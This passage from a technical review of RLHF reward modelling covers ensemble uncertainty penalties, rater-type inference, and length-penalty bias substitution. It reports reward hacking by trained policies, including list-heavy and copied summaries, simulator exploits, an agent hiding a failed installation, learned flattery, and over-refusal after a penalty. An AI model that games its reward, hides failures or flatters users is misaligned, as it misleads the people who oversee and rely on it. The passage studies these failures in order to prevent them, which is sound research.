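4. When β is small, the lowest score dominates the average. If a share q of the members give the lowest score m, the formula is close to m + β · ln(1/q), which approaches m as β shrinks. This is the worst-case rule.

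The expression in step 2 is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution. The scores in the example don't, because they form two separate groups.

| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.2 | −1.68 | −5.9 |

In the last row, the approximation gives a reward far below every member's score, and no weighted average of those scores could be that low. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem but still recommend the approximation as the default for small ensembles, because a single low score can distort the exact formula. The approximation is also unreliable with few members, since the variance estimated from five has a typical error of about 71%. A sensible precaution would be to use the lowest member's score whenever the approximation falls below it.

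RLHF multiplies an output's starting probability by exp(r/β). At β = 1, eight members' scores would multiply the disputed answer's probability by 7.4, and the other two members' scores would multiply it by 0.14. Using the mean score is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of these multipliers, which is 3.3. Using the formula is equivalent to taking their harmonic mean, which is only 0.63 because it depends mostly on the smallest values.

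Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, β · ln E[exp(r/β)], by treating the reward as unknown and averaging over its possible values. It gives the disputed answer a reward of 1.78 at β = 1, so uncertainty raises the reward. The mathematics alone doesn't determine which version to use. The reason to choose the pessimistic one is that training moves the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates, so a high but disputed score is more likely than usual to be a mistake.

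It is doubtful that developers should take λ directly from the KL coefficient. For the coefficient of 0.01 that worked well for Coste and colleagues, the formula gives λ = 50, but they used λ = 0.1 in one of their reinforcement learning comparisons and found that many values worked. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may be compensating for poor variance estimates. They set the two coefficients equal only for simplicity and report no experiments.

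### Errors that the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, studied how much the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed, which also changed the texts each version saw. They then fine-tuned each version five times for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries faithful to a source document. This gave 25 reward models of each size for each task.

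The 25 models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data. For the largest models on Reddit summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 outputs, they gave the top score to different outputs more than half the time in the Reddit and assistant tasks. The comparisons left much of the reward undetermined, and that part depended on the random seed.

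Ensembles benefited from these differences. With best-of-n on Reddit summaries, the summaries picked by a single reward model of the largest size beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble of five reward models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and five from different runs raised it to 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it could have shared some of the ensemble members' errors. A separate language model, PaLM 2, also preferred the ensembles' outputs, but its judgments showed more reward hacking under reinforcement learning than the first judge's had.

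Some of the hacking occurred even with members from different pretraining runs:

- In the assistant task, about 8% of the answers in the raters' data were lists, whether raters had preferred or rejected them. After reinforcement learning, about half of answers were lists for three of the five members and for the ensemble as a whole.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer stretches of the original post. Raters had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying.
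- Policies trained for faithfulness wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers in them, since a summary that claims less contains fewer mistakes.

The lists are the most surprising result, because most members of the ensemble had learned to favor them even though raters showed no preference for them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for outputs near the boundary between good and bad in the training data, but underestimate it for outputs far from that data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

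Their results also suggest a drawback of ensembles whose members share most of one network, since the members then share its pretraining. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members with their own adjustments throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in their output layers.

### Agreement on a wrong score

The errors in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment came from unfamiliar outputs, so comparing those outputs could reveal the errors. Hidden context can make every member of the ensemble wrong even about outputs that raters often compare. Given enough of the college company's comparisons, every member would score the Pell Grant information at about −1.39 relative to leaving it out. The mean, the minimum and the variance-penalised score would therefore all be about −1.39, although the information is worth 3.2 to the average student.

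More data would bring the members' scores closer together but would not correct the error they share. If each member learned from its own random sample of 100 comparisons, its score would typically be within about 0.25 of −1.39. With 10,000 comparisons each, the typical distance would be 0.025. An ensemble's agreement is therefore no evidence that a reward is safe to optimise, because the members may all share the same omission. Eisenstein and colleagues did not test for hidden context, but this conclusion follows from how reward models are fitted, since a different seed doesn't change the scores that best match the comparisons.

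Coste and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of comparisons at random to imitate disagreement, but that doesn't test this case. Random mislabelling makes the better output's lead look smaller without reversing it, whereas the Pell Grant score has the wrong sign.

A penalty for uncertainty could worsen the error where data are scarce. If few comparisons involved the grant, the ensemble members' scores for it would probably vary more than their scores for essay tips, and the penalty would reduce a score that was already too low.

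An ensemble does detect errors that vary with the seed. In one of Eisenstein and colleagues' examples, a single member gave an off-topic reply a good score, and combining it with the other members reduced the damage. Disagreement can also show developers where to collect more comparisons, which is a better response to epistemic uncertainty than a permanent penalty. *UMM-RM* warns that improving a single reward model can leave systematic biases in place. The same is true of an ensemble whose members all learn from the same biased data.

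To detect differences between raters, developers would have to train the ensemble's members on different raters' choices. Giving each member a random sample of comparisons wouldn't do this, because every large sample would contain about four choices by wealthier students for each one by a poorer student. Assigning all of a rater's choices to one member could work if each member had only a few raters, so that the mix of incomes varied between members. But this requires a record of who made each choice, and the minimum rule would still use the lowest score any member gave the output.

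### Whether the uncertainty estimates are accurate

Even for epistemic uncertainty, a penalty is only as good as the estimate behind it. A reward model's predictions are *calibrated* if the outcomes to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *RewardUQ* tested four ways of estimating uncertainty:

- an ensemble of small networks on top of one frozen language model
- an ensemble whose members each make their own lightweight adjustments to every layer of the language model
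- *dropout*, which runs one model repeatedly with different parts switched off at random
- a Bayesian method, which uses a single linear output layer and calculates how uncertain its weights are

The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each and tested it on RewardBench. The language models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, though the second and third methods needed too much computing power to test above 4 billion. Each method predicted a range for every score, and the researchers called a prediction confident if the two answers' ranges didn't overlap. Their ranking added credit for confident correct predictions and subtracted it for confident wrong ones.

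The Bayesian method did best in most settings but lost to the ensemble of small networks on one of the datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that kept the language model frozen improved greatly when it had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million preference pairs. When they used an ordinary language model, they did worse than the two methods that adjusted the whole network. Most earlier studies had used ordinary language models, so their ensembles may have been weaker than necessary. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

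The methods were similarly calibrated. For two representative models, the average gap between predicted and actual win rates was below 10 percentage points. The error in the upper and lower bounds was below 1 point, but that is an easier standard because it counts only win rates that fall outside the bounds, so bounds of 0% and 100% would always have zero error.

Good calibration doesn't protect against hidden context either. A reward model that predicts a 20% win rate for the grant information is perfectly calibrated, because the information wins 20% of comparisons. Calibration measures how well a model predicts raters' choices, but the problem in the college example is what those choices leave out. *RewardUQ* also did not train any policies, in order to judge the estimates separately from the many other things that affect reinforcement learning, so its results don't show which method would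 best prevent reward hacking.

### Discounting disputed rewards during training

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, did train policies, in grid worlds and simulations of walking and hopping robots. The method combines two kinds of uncertainty. With the settings in the paper, it divides the estimated value of an action by

1 + (spread of five value estimates) + (spread of three raters' rewards)

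and chooses the action with the highest result. The five estimates form an ensemble, though its members predict total future reward and not the immediate score of one output. The three raters are simulated.

In the grid worlds, reaching the goal earns 10, and entering a trap square earns 4 even though it is bad behaviour. On the largest grid, a standard agent visited traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes, while Singha's agent visited them 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. Training Singha's agent took two to three times the resources. On a smaller grid, the standard agent made 16.2 trap visits per episode. Discounting only by the spread of value estimates reduced this to 4, discounting only by the raters' disagreement reduced it to 9, and using both reduced it to almost zero.

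On the largest grid, Singha's agent avoided the traps but must often have failed to reach the goal. It earned an average reward of only 1.23, which the paper presents as the intended result of passing up the traps. An agent that reached the goal every time would earn at least 2 per episode, even after the maximum step penalty of 8. A policy can always avoid reward hacking by achieving very little, so a fair test of pessimism has to measure true utility as well as the number of hacks.

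The simulation was also designed so that raters disagreed more about the traps, which made them unusually easy to identify. One rater's errors had a standard deviation of 1.0 on trap squares and 0.2 everywhere else. Singha assumes that large errors in the reward come with high uncertainty, either among the value estimates or among the raters. This assumption fails when an AI agent hides a failed installation. All the raters see the same empty log, so they can agree on its value, and so can every model that learns from them.

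The robot simulations had no such marked traps. In the walking task, standard agents reached returns of about 350, apparently by exploiting flaws in the physics simulator. Singha's agent stayed at about 110, close to the 108.3 of a separate policy trained with a penalty for jerky movement. This result is better evidence that discounting can restrain a policy without stopping it from functioning. However, none of the experiments involved language models or human raters.

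Developers can also add pessimism elsewhere. Hahami and colleagues describe work from 2025 that fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic, and other work that adds pessimism to the policy's objective. A method from 2026 uses the reward model's uncertainty to decide which cases to send to a stronger language model for judgement. This could be a better use of an ensemble than a penalty, because the stronger model might find that an output with conflicting scores is good. But the method would probably not send the Pell Grant information, because the ensemble's members would give it similar scores.

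## Inferring the types of rater behind the data

If the college company had recorded family income, it could have trained separate reward models for wealthier and poorer students. Without that record, it can look for groups in the students' choices, since students who want to read about the grant may have other preferences in common. Such an unrecorded group is called a *latent type*. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) infer raters' types, train a policy for each type and then combine the policies into one.

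### Sorting raters and training policies in turn

Their method, EM-DPO, applies *expectation-maximisation*, a standard statistical procedure for data from unlabelled groups, to Rafailov and colleagues' way of fitting a policy directly to choices. The developer picks a number of types, K, and proceeds as follows:

1. Make K copies of the starting policy, and sort the raters roughly into groups with a simple clustering algorithm.
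2. Calculate each rater's probability of belonging to each type, given that rater's choices and how common each type seems to be.
3. Retrain each policy on all the choices, weighting every choice by the probability that its rater belongs to that policy's type. Update the estimate of how common each type is.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. The experiments used five rounds.

Step 2 applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the current estimates are that a fifth of students belong to a type that chooses grant information 90% of the time, and the rest to a type that chooses it 20% of the time. A student who chooses it once has a 53% chance of belonging to the first type, so she counts about equally towards both policies. If she chooses it on two different prompts, the chance is 84%, and on three it is 96%. The method therefore works much better when developers know which choices came from the same person.

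To combine the policies, Chidambaram and colleagues use *regret*, the average reward a type would get from its own policy minus what it gets from the combined one. They look for the policy that minimizes the largest regret of any type, with the usual KL penalty. Their less computationally demanding algorithm trains a policy on everyone's choices, measures each type's regret, gives more weight to the types with the most regret and trains again.

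In the college example, mentioning the grant is worth −1 to wealthier students and +20 to poorer ones. If the assistant mentions it with probability p, their regrets are p and 20(1 − p), respectively. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 20/21, so without a KL penalty the assistant would mention the grant 95% of the time. Mean utility would be 3.05, close to the maximum of 3.2.

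This calculation uses the true utilities, which students' choices might not reveal. A method that gave both groups equal stakes would mention the grant half the time.

### Why pairs are not enough

Suppose raters compare three answers, A, B and C. In one population, everyone is indifferent and chooses at random. In another, half the raters rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A.

| Question | Everyone indifferent | Two opposed halves |
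|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 50% each | 50% each |
| B or C? | 50% each | 50% each |
| A or C? | 50% each | 50% each |
| Which of the three is best? | 33% each | A 50%, B 0%, C 50% |
| How often is B in the middle? | 33% | 100% |

If each rater judges only one pair, the two populations can't be told apart, however many raters there are. The difference matters because any answer would suit the first population, while each half of the second could be given its favourite. Asking raters one question about all three answers distinguishes the two populations.

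Chidambaram and colleagues prove a version of this for raters who choose probabilistically. They assume that a rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, such as relevance and style, with weights w that vary between raters. If half of raters have weights w and half have −w, the chance that a random rater prefers one answer to another is

½ · σ(w · d) + ½ · σ(−w · d) = ½

where σ is the logistic function and d is the difference between the answers' features. The result is ½ for every pair and every w, so the choices don't reveal the weights.

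With three answers, the symmetry no longer hides the types. Suppose A, B and C score 2, 0 and −2 for half the raters, and −2, 0 and 2 for the other half. If raters choose each answer with probability proportional to exp(score), the three-answer version of the Bradley-Terry model, A and C each win 44% of the time and B wins 12%. Indifferent raters would choose each answer a third of the time.

The general result comes from a 2012 econometrics paper by Fox and colleagues. It states that one choice from each of infinitely many raters determines the whole distribution of weights if four conditions hold:

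- Raters choose from at least three answers.
- The answers' features vary in every direction, over a range that includes zero.
- A rater's weights are independent of the features of the prompts and answers that the rater sees.
- The distribution of weights doesn't have extremely heavy tails. (Formally, its moments must satisfy *Carleman's condition*, which limits how fast they grow. Normal and uniform distributions meet it.)

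Three-way choices supply information that more pairs would not, as do the anchors that fix the spread of a distributional reward model. A developer whose raters already rank several outputs at a time, as InstructGPT's did, could collect these choices with little extra effort by keeping the rankings whole instead of breaking them into pairs.

The proof covers only raters who each make one comparison, so it doesn't fully support the paper's subtitle, "The Necessity of Ternary Preferences". Two comparisons from the same person would distinguish the populations in the table. In the divided population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while indifferent raters who choose A over B would choose B over C only half the time. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied pairs from one rater determine that rater's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features,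 which is very large in a realistic reward model.

Even a perfect estimate of the rater types wouldn't show whether an even split came from lasting differences between raters. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines the possibility that raters have no preference but are forced to choose. A "no preference" button would help distinguish the two cases, because indifferent raters could use it and raters with opposing preferences would not.

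### Tests on simulated raters

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In one test, they invented three personalities and simulated raters who each made one choice, from either two or three short phrases such as "act wild and crazy". The second personality had exactly the opposite tastes to the first, so choices between two phrases could not distinguish them. The table shows how often the best available policy for each personality predicted its choices.

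| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types known in advance | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Simple clustering, three-way choices | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| Simple clustering, pairs | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| One policy for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

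Three-way choices helped with the opposed pair, as the theory predicts, but EM-DPO remained far below the accuracy it could have reached if the raters' types were known. For the third personality, a single policy did better. If each accuracy comes from the 256 evaluation examples listed in the paper's settings, its standard error is about three points, so some of these differences could be chance. A three-way choice also gives more information than a pairwise one, because the winner beats two rivals, so a fairer control would give the pairwise version twice as many raters.

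The other test simulated people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan using real opinion polls, with 32 pairwise choices from each of 1,500 raters. Averaged over the four countries, accuracy was 73.5% for EM-DPO, 73.0% for a single policy and 74.0% for a method given each rater's country. But EM-DPO's policies favoured the chosen answers by wider margins than any other method's, including the one given the countries. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO found structure within countries, but a policy can also widen its margins by becoming more confident.

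Combining the policies gave clearer gains. In the poll test, the largest regret for any type of rater was 1.73 with the combined policy, compared with 3.18 for a single policy trained on everyone. In the personality test, the figures were 3.44 and 4.14. However, the researchers calculated these regrets using rewards derived from their own inferred policies, so the regrets would also be wrong if the method sorted raters badly.

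### Adapting to a person from a few choices

A list of types is a crude description of people whose preferences vary continuously. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) instead describes each rater by a list of numbers, z. One network, the encoder, takes several of a rater's choices and outputs a probability distribution over z. A second network, the reward model, takes a prompt, an answer and a z drawn from that distribution, and scores the answer. Training adjusts both networks to predict the rater's other choices, with a penalty that keeps the distribution over z close to a standard one. A new user answers a few questions, and the encoder estimates her z from her answers.

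The method's only extra requirement is a record of which choices came from the same rater. It doesn't need age, income or any other personal detail. Poddar and colleagues compared it with an ordinary reward model and with Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional reward model, again using simulated raters. In the first test, raters ranked kinds of pet. In the others, each rater judged answers by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty.

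| Test (language model) | Ordinary | Distributional | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, disputed pairs only (GPT-2) | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Two types of rater (GPT-2) | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Two types of rater (Llama 2) | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |
| Four types of rater (GPT-2) | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

A distributional model can represent disagreement, but it gives every user the same range of scores, so it can't predict which side a given user will take. The researchers had removed the pairs on which all raters agreed, so a model with a single score for each response was unlikely to do better than chance. The advantage of inferring rater types would be smaller on ordinary data. When the pets test included undisputed pairs, the ordinary model reached 94.9% accuracy.

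Comparisons don't fix the scale of rewards, so two users with the same tastes could get scores of very different sizes, which made it hard to train a shared policy. Poddar and colleagues solved this by replacing an output's score with its average predicted chance of beating other outputs, which always lies between 0 and 1. This improved the performance of their simulated robots, but it also removes most of the information about which users care more. In the same simulations, choosing the most informative questions for a new user halved the number needed for equal performance. The language experiments measured the accuracy of reward models, not the quality of a trained policy's answers.

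### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer who must give everyone the same policy can also maximise the reward of whichever group gets least. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) assign each rater to a single group, the one whose reward model best predicts that rater's choices, then retrain the reward models and repeat. They then train one policy, at each step improving the reward of the group that is doing worst. Like variational preference learning, this requires a record of which choices came from the same rater, but it needs no data from a new user.

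Their experiments show that a single reward model can predict a minority's preferences poorly. With two equally large groups of raters, simulated by GPT-4, the reward model predicted the first group's choices 66.8% of the time and the second's 70.4%. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy rose to 71.6% for the first group and fell to 42% for the second, which is worse than guessing.

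The MaxMin policies did better than single-reward policies trained on such unbalanced data. In one of three tests, the minority's win rate against the original model was 55.6% for MaxMin and 45.0% for the single-reward policy. However, the researchers seem to have trained MaxMin on equal numbers from each group, so a fairer comparison is with the single-reward policy trained on equal numbers, which won 52.6% for the same group. Across the three tests, MaxMin led that policy by between 2 and 8 points for the minority, and with only 50 test prompts, differences of this size could easily be chance.

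The rule's deeper problem is that, like a cautious score based on a low quantile, it depends on which option counts as zero. Regret avoids this problem. The table applies the different rules to the college example, using the true utilities and no KL penalty.

| Rule | Chance of mentioning the grant | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100% | 3.2 |
| Smallest worst regret | 95% | 3.05 |
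| Highest minimum, leaving the grant out counts as 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Highest minimum, mentioning it counts as 0 | 100% | 3.2 |

In the third row, wealthier students are the worst-off group whenever the assistant mentions the grant, because only their reward is below zero. Regret is a difference between two rewards for the same type, so it doesn't depend on where zero is set.

Later work has analysed MaxMin-RLHF more than tested it. *MPO* (2025) shows that the MaxMin rule generalises the common practice of adding up several rewards with fixed weights, and argues that both have notable practical limitations. Chidambaram and colleagues call MaxMin-RLHF one of the two methods closest to theirs and criticise it for assigning each rater outright to one type, but their experiments include neither it nor variational preference learning. There is no good evidence yet on which of these three methods would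 work best with real raters.

### When raters write their own prompts

EM-DPO assumes that a rater's type doesn't influence which prompts the rater sees. Chidambaram and colleagues justify this by saying that developers assign prompts at random. That can be true of hired raters, but ChatGPT's users write their own prompts and then rate the answers.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) analyses this as *confounding*, in which a hidden factor affects both what people are shown and how they respond. In its example, medical experts ask more specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do.

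In an extreme case, more data wouldn't help. Suppose only experts ask specialised questions, and they choose the technical answer 90% of the time. Everyone else asks simple questions and chooses the technical answer 10% of the time. Perhaps specialised questions lead anyone to prefer technical answers, or perhaps experts prefer them whatever the question. Both explanations fit the data perfectly. But if a patient who isn't an expert asks a specialised question, the chance that she will prefer the technical answer is 90% under the first explanation and 10% under the second. More ratings from the same users would include no such patient. Knowing each rater's type wouldn't help either, because the data would still lack non-experts asking specialised questions and experts asking simple ones.

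In causal inference, *overlap* is the requirement that every kind of person sees every kind of case. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested its importance with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, including the extra labels that Siththaranjan and colleagues had generated. They told the reward models each rater's aim and varied how often that aim matched the type of prompt. When the aim and prompt type always matched in the training data, as in the original dataset, all three models scored below 55% on mismatched examples, such as a helpfulness rater judging a prompt meant to provoke harm. Accuracy on those examples improved as the training data included more of them.

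A model with a shared description of the text and a separate output for each aim was more accurate than one that took the aim as an extra input. Accuracy rose further when the researchers trained the shared description to contain as little information about the rater's aim as possible. But both methods required knowing each rater's aim, which a developer doesn't know when the rater types are hidden.

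Partial overlap is less serious but can require a lot of data. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on answers in which truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated to different degrees. On answers that broke the pattern, accuracy was 64.5% after training with no correlation and 57.8% after training with a correlation of 0.9. In principle, unlimited data would close that gap.

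They recommend that developers collecting data assign prompts at random, ask raters for reasons, and show them pairs of answers that differ in only one respect. The college company could show some questions about paying for college to students who would never have asked them.

### Privacy, small groups and harmful tastes

Choices linked to the same person can reveal things she never disclosed. If the company infers that a student belongs to the type that wants grant information, it has in effect guessed her family's income. Leaving out demographic details, as variational preference learning does, only partly solves this, because z may encode the same facts. Three-way choices are a better solution because, if the theorem's conditions hold, developers can estimate how common each type is from one unlinked choice per rater. A combined policy then doesn't need to know who is asking. Personalised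 answers do need some information about the user, but the assistant could ask her whether she wants to hear about financial aid.

With too few types, the algorithm will merge a minority into a larger group. With too many, it may treat noise as a type, and the memory required grows in proportion to the number of types. Chidambaram and colleagues choose the number by checking accuracy and margins on detailed data from a small, varied set of people. They settled on four types for both tests, although the personality test had only three. Their check can't detect a group that nobody thought to include. Once the method finds a small type, though, the worst-regret rule protects it as much as a large one. The rule also gives a few raters who misreport their preferences a lot of influence, so developers should check that a type reappears among new raters before protecting it.

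Perhaps models should not satisfy every preference. A personalised reward could learn within a few questions that a user likes flattery. In Poddar and colleagues' test, one type of rater cares about helpfulness and ignores honesty, so training a policy for that type would not reward honesty. Developers could personalise only matters of taste, such as length and tone, and keep the same standards of honesty and safety for everyone. Separating the types of rater makes this easier, because an ordinary reward model learns to favour flattery without showing which raters prefer it.

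Someone must also choose the rule for combining the types' preferences, and researchers recommend different ones. Shirali and colleagues favour the average reward across types, while Chakraborty and colleagues protect the group with the least reward and Chidambaram and colleagues protect the type with the most regret. *The Sign Estimator* argues that the standard method gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little, and proposes a simple alternative. Ordinary RLHF follows one such rule, the Borda count, whether or not anyone intended it to. It would be a mistake to leave the choice to whoever writes the training code. A developer who has inferred the types can at least publish how much each type would lose under each rule, so that the people affected can object.

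## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Sorting raters by type doesn't help with a bias that most of them share. For example, raters tend to prefer longer answers, and reward models learn to score them higher. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) concluded that RLHF depends surprisingly heavily on making answers longer. A common fix is to subtract the effect of length from the reward model's scores, or to penalize the policy for every word. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that such a correction can replace one bias with another, and that the usual tests can't detect when this happens.

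### Twelve training runs

Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chat model against an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They subtracted a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each answer's score. They trained four times at each setting, using a different random seed and 600 steps for each run.

They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, and asked for a percentage confidence with each answer. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and a flattery test in which a user challenges the model's answer.

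| Average result | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answers (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the highest penalty, the gap between stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, because accuracy fell by 15 points and confidence rose by 4. Confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. The chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. The changes in MMLU and in the flattery test were not significant.

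The runs without the penalty stayed close to the starting values, so the penalty caused the damage. But the size of the damage is uncertain. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the highest penalty is 29% to 52%, which suggests that the four runs differed a lot.

The highest penalty also overcorrected the bias, making answers shorter than they had been before any training. The penalty of 4 brought length back to roughly its starting value, with changes in confidence and accuracy that were within the margin of error. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to having only four seeds, but it could also mean that a moderate correction does little harm.

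### Why confidence changed when length was the target

Undesired features of an answer often occur together or exclude each other. Expressing doubt takes words, so a length penalty discourages it. Reward models may add to this effect. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, found that reward models scored the same answer higher when it came with a higher stated confidence.

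A simple model shows how the features move together. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of length, confidence and accuracy, and that the starting policy's outputs follow a normal distribution, with each feature measured in standard deviations. If a correction removes the length term, which had weight a, the average of each feature changes by

−(a/β) · (the feature's correlation with length)

Suppose a and β are both 1, and length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence and 0.25 with accuracy. The correction then shortens answers by one standard deviation, raises confidence by 0.5 standard deviations and lowers accuracy by 0.25 standard deviations.

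Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimisation pressure moving from one feature to another. But the reward's weight on confidence cancels out in their formula, so confidence would rise just as much if the reward ignored confidence entirely. The old reward for length had been keeping confidence low, and the correction removed that effect. In a real reward model, a reward for confidence could make the change larger. The researchers did not check whether the reward model gave higher scores to the more confident outputs of their trained policies, but they suggest a regression that would test this.

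The problem may not be specific to confidence. Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of length penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was that the models refused too often. They did not compare the refusal rate with that of a policy trained without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused the refusals.

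### The possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained with a correction to one trained without it. They classify the correction by its effect on true utility and on the undesired features it did not target.

| True utility | Other undesired features unchanged | Another undesired feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
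| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

*Reward bias substitution* covers the two lower cells on the right. The researchers treat TriviaQA accuracy as true utility and confidence as an undesired feature, so they classify the penalty of 8 as harmful substitution.

Overcorrection can have two causes, and developers can tell which one applies by trying weaker versions of the correction. If some weaker version improves true utility, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction removed something useful, as a length correction would if the extra words contained information.

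Another class, *audit-distribution sensitivity*, applies when the outcome depends on which data the developers used to estimate the bias. For example, a length correction fitted to human choices might succeed while one fitted to an AI judge's choices causes substitution.

### What an audit can't detect

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of outputs, the *audit distribution*, such as the answer pairs in a reward model benchmark. The outputs that the trained policy produces form the *policy-induced distribution*. A standard correction measures how much the reward depends on length in the audit outputs and subtracts that amount, so it is bound to pass a length audit on the same outputs.

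Lamparth and colleagues prove that a more thorough audit wouldn't solve the problem. Their proof uses the same reward, correction and audit outputs with four different starting policies. The table adapts the proof to the example above, with a change of sign so that confidence rises and with accuracy standing for true utility.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
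|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The correlations are calculated from each starting policy's outputs. The audit outputs are the same in all four rows, and so are their scores before and after the correction. Any statistic calculated from them is therefore also the same, even if the auditor knows the true utility of every audit output.

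The proof assumes that the audit outputs come from a source other than the starting policy. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who audited the starting policy's outputs and knew β could reweight them by exp(r/β) to estimate what training would do. That estimate is unreliable when training favours outputs that the starting policy rarely produces.

The proof shows only that audits can't always identify the outcome, so they can still be useful. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimised against each. The rank correlation between the models' accuracy on a standard benchmark and the quality of the resulting outputs was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. A developer could reasonably use an audit to discard bad reward models, but not to certify a correction.

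### Measuring the right features

A second theorem states that developers can always identify the outcome if they measure true utility and every undesired feature on the outputs of both policies. This is nearly true by definition, because those measurements define the classes, but they are difficult to obtain.

The conclusion drawn from the length-penalty experiment depends heavily on what is measured. A developer who measured only length, MMLU accuracy and flattery would have concluded that the penalty of 8 only shortened answers. Also testing the model on TriviaQA would have led the developer to conclude that the penalty was an overcorrection, or a harmful substitution once confidence was measured too. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a developer can claim only that no substitution occurred among the features measured.

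Their definition of an undesired feature also misses cases. A feature counts as undesired only if it adds no information about true utility once the prompt and the other features are known. If longer answers are even slightly more useful, length doesn't qualify, so a flattery correction that made answers much longer would not count as substitution. Preference data can't settle which features matter, because choices alone don't identify causes. The classes also rely on averages, so they miss a policy that becomes more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones.

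Hidden context makes the theorem even harder to apply, because it can affect both the list of features and the measure of true utility. A length penalty would make the college assistant even more likely to drop its paragraph about the Pell Grant. Suppose the company checks the new policy for length, confidence and flattery, then asks students which version they prefer. Of the three features, only length has changed, and 80% of students prefer the new answers, so the company records a success. If the old assistant always mentioned the grant and the new one never does, mean utility has fallen by 3.2. To notice the change, the company would have had to list mentions of financial aid as a feature, and it had no reason to do so unless it already knew that some students needed them.

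Experts can also disagree about true utility. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues, in which three psychiatrists rated the same AI responses using the same rubric. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Interviews traced the differences to incompatible clinical approaches rather than carelessness. So the same correction could count as a success by one psychiatrist's ratings and an overcorrection by another's.

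### Two published corrections retested

Lamparth and colleagues retested two length corrections on five reward models. One comes from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), which estimates the typical reward at each length and subtracts it. For each output, the method fits a straight line of reward against length to the outputs closest to it in length, giving the nearest the most weight. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers.

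The other correction, labeled *probe* in the table below, comes from *One Bias After Another* (2026), which Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer also co-wrote. It finds the direction in the reward model's internal state that separates long answers from short ones to the same prompt, and removes that direction.

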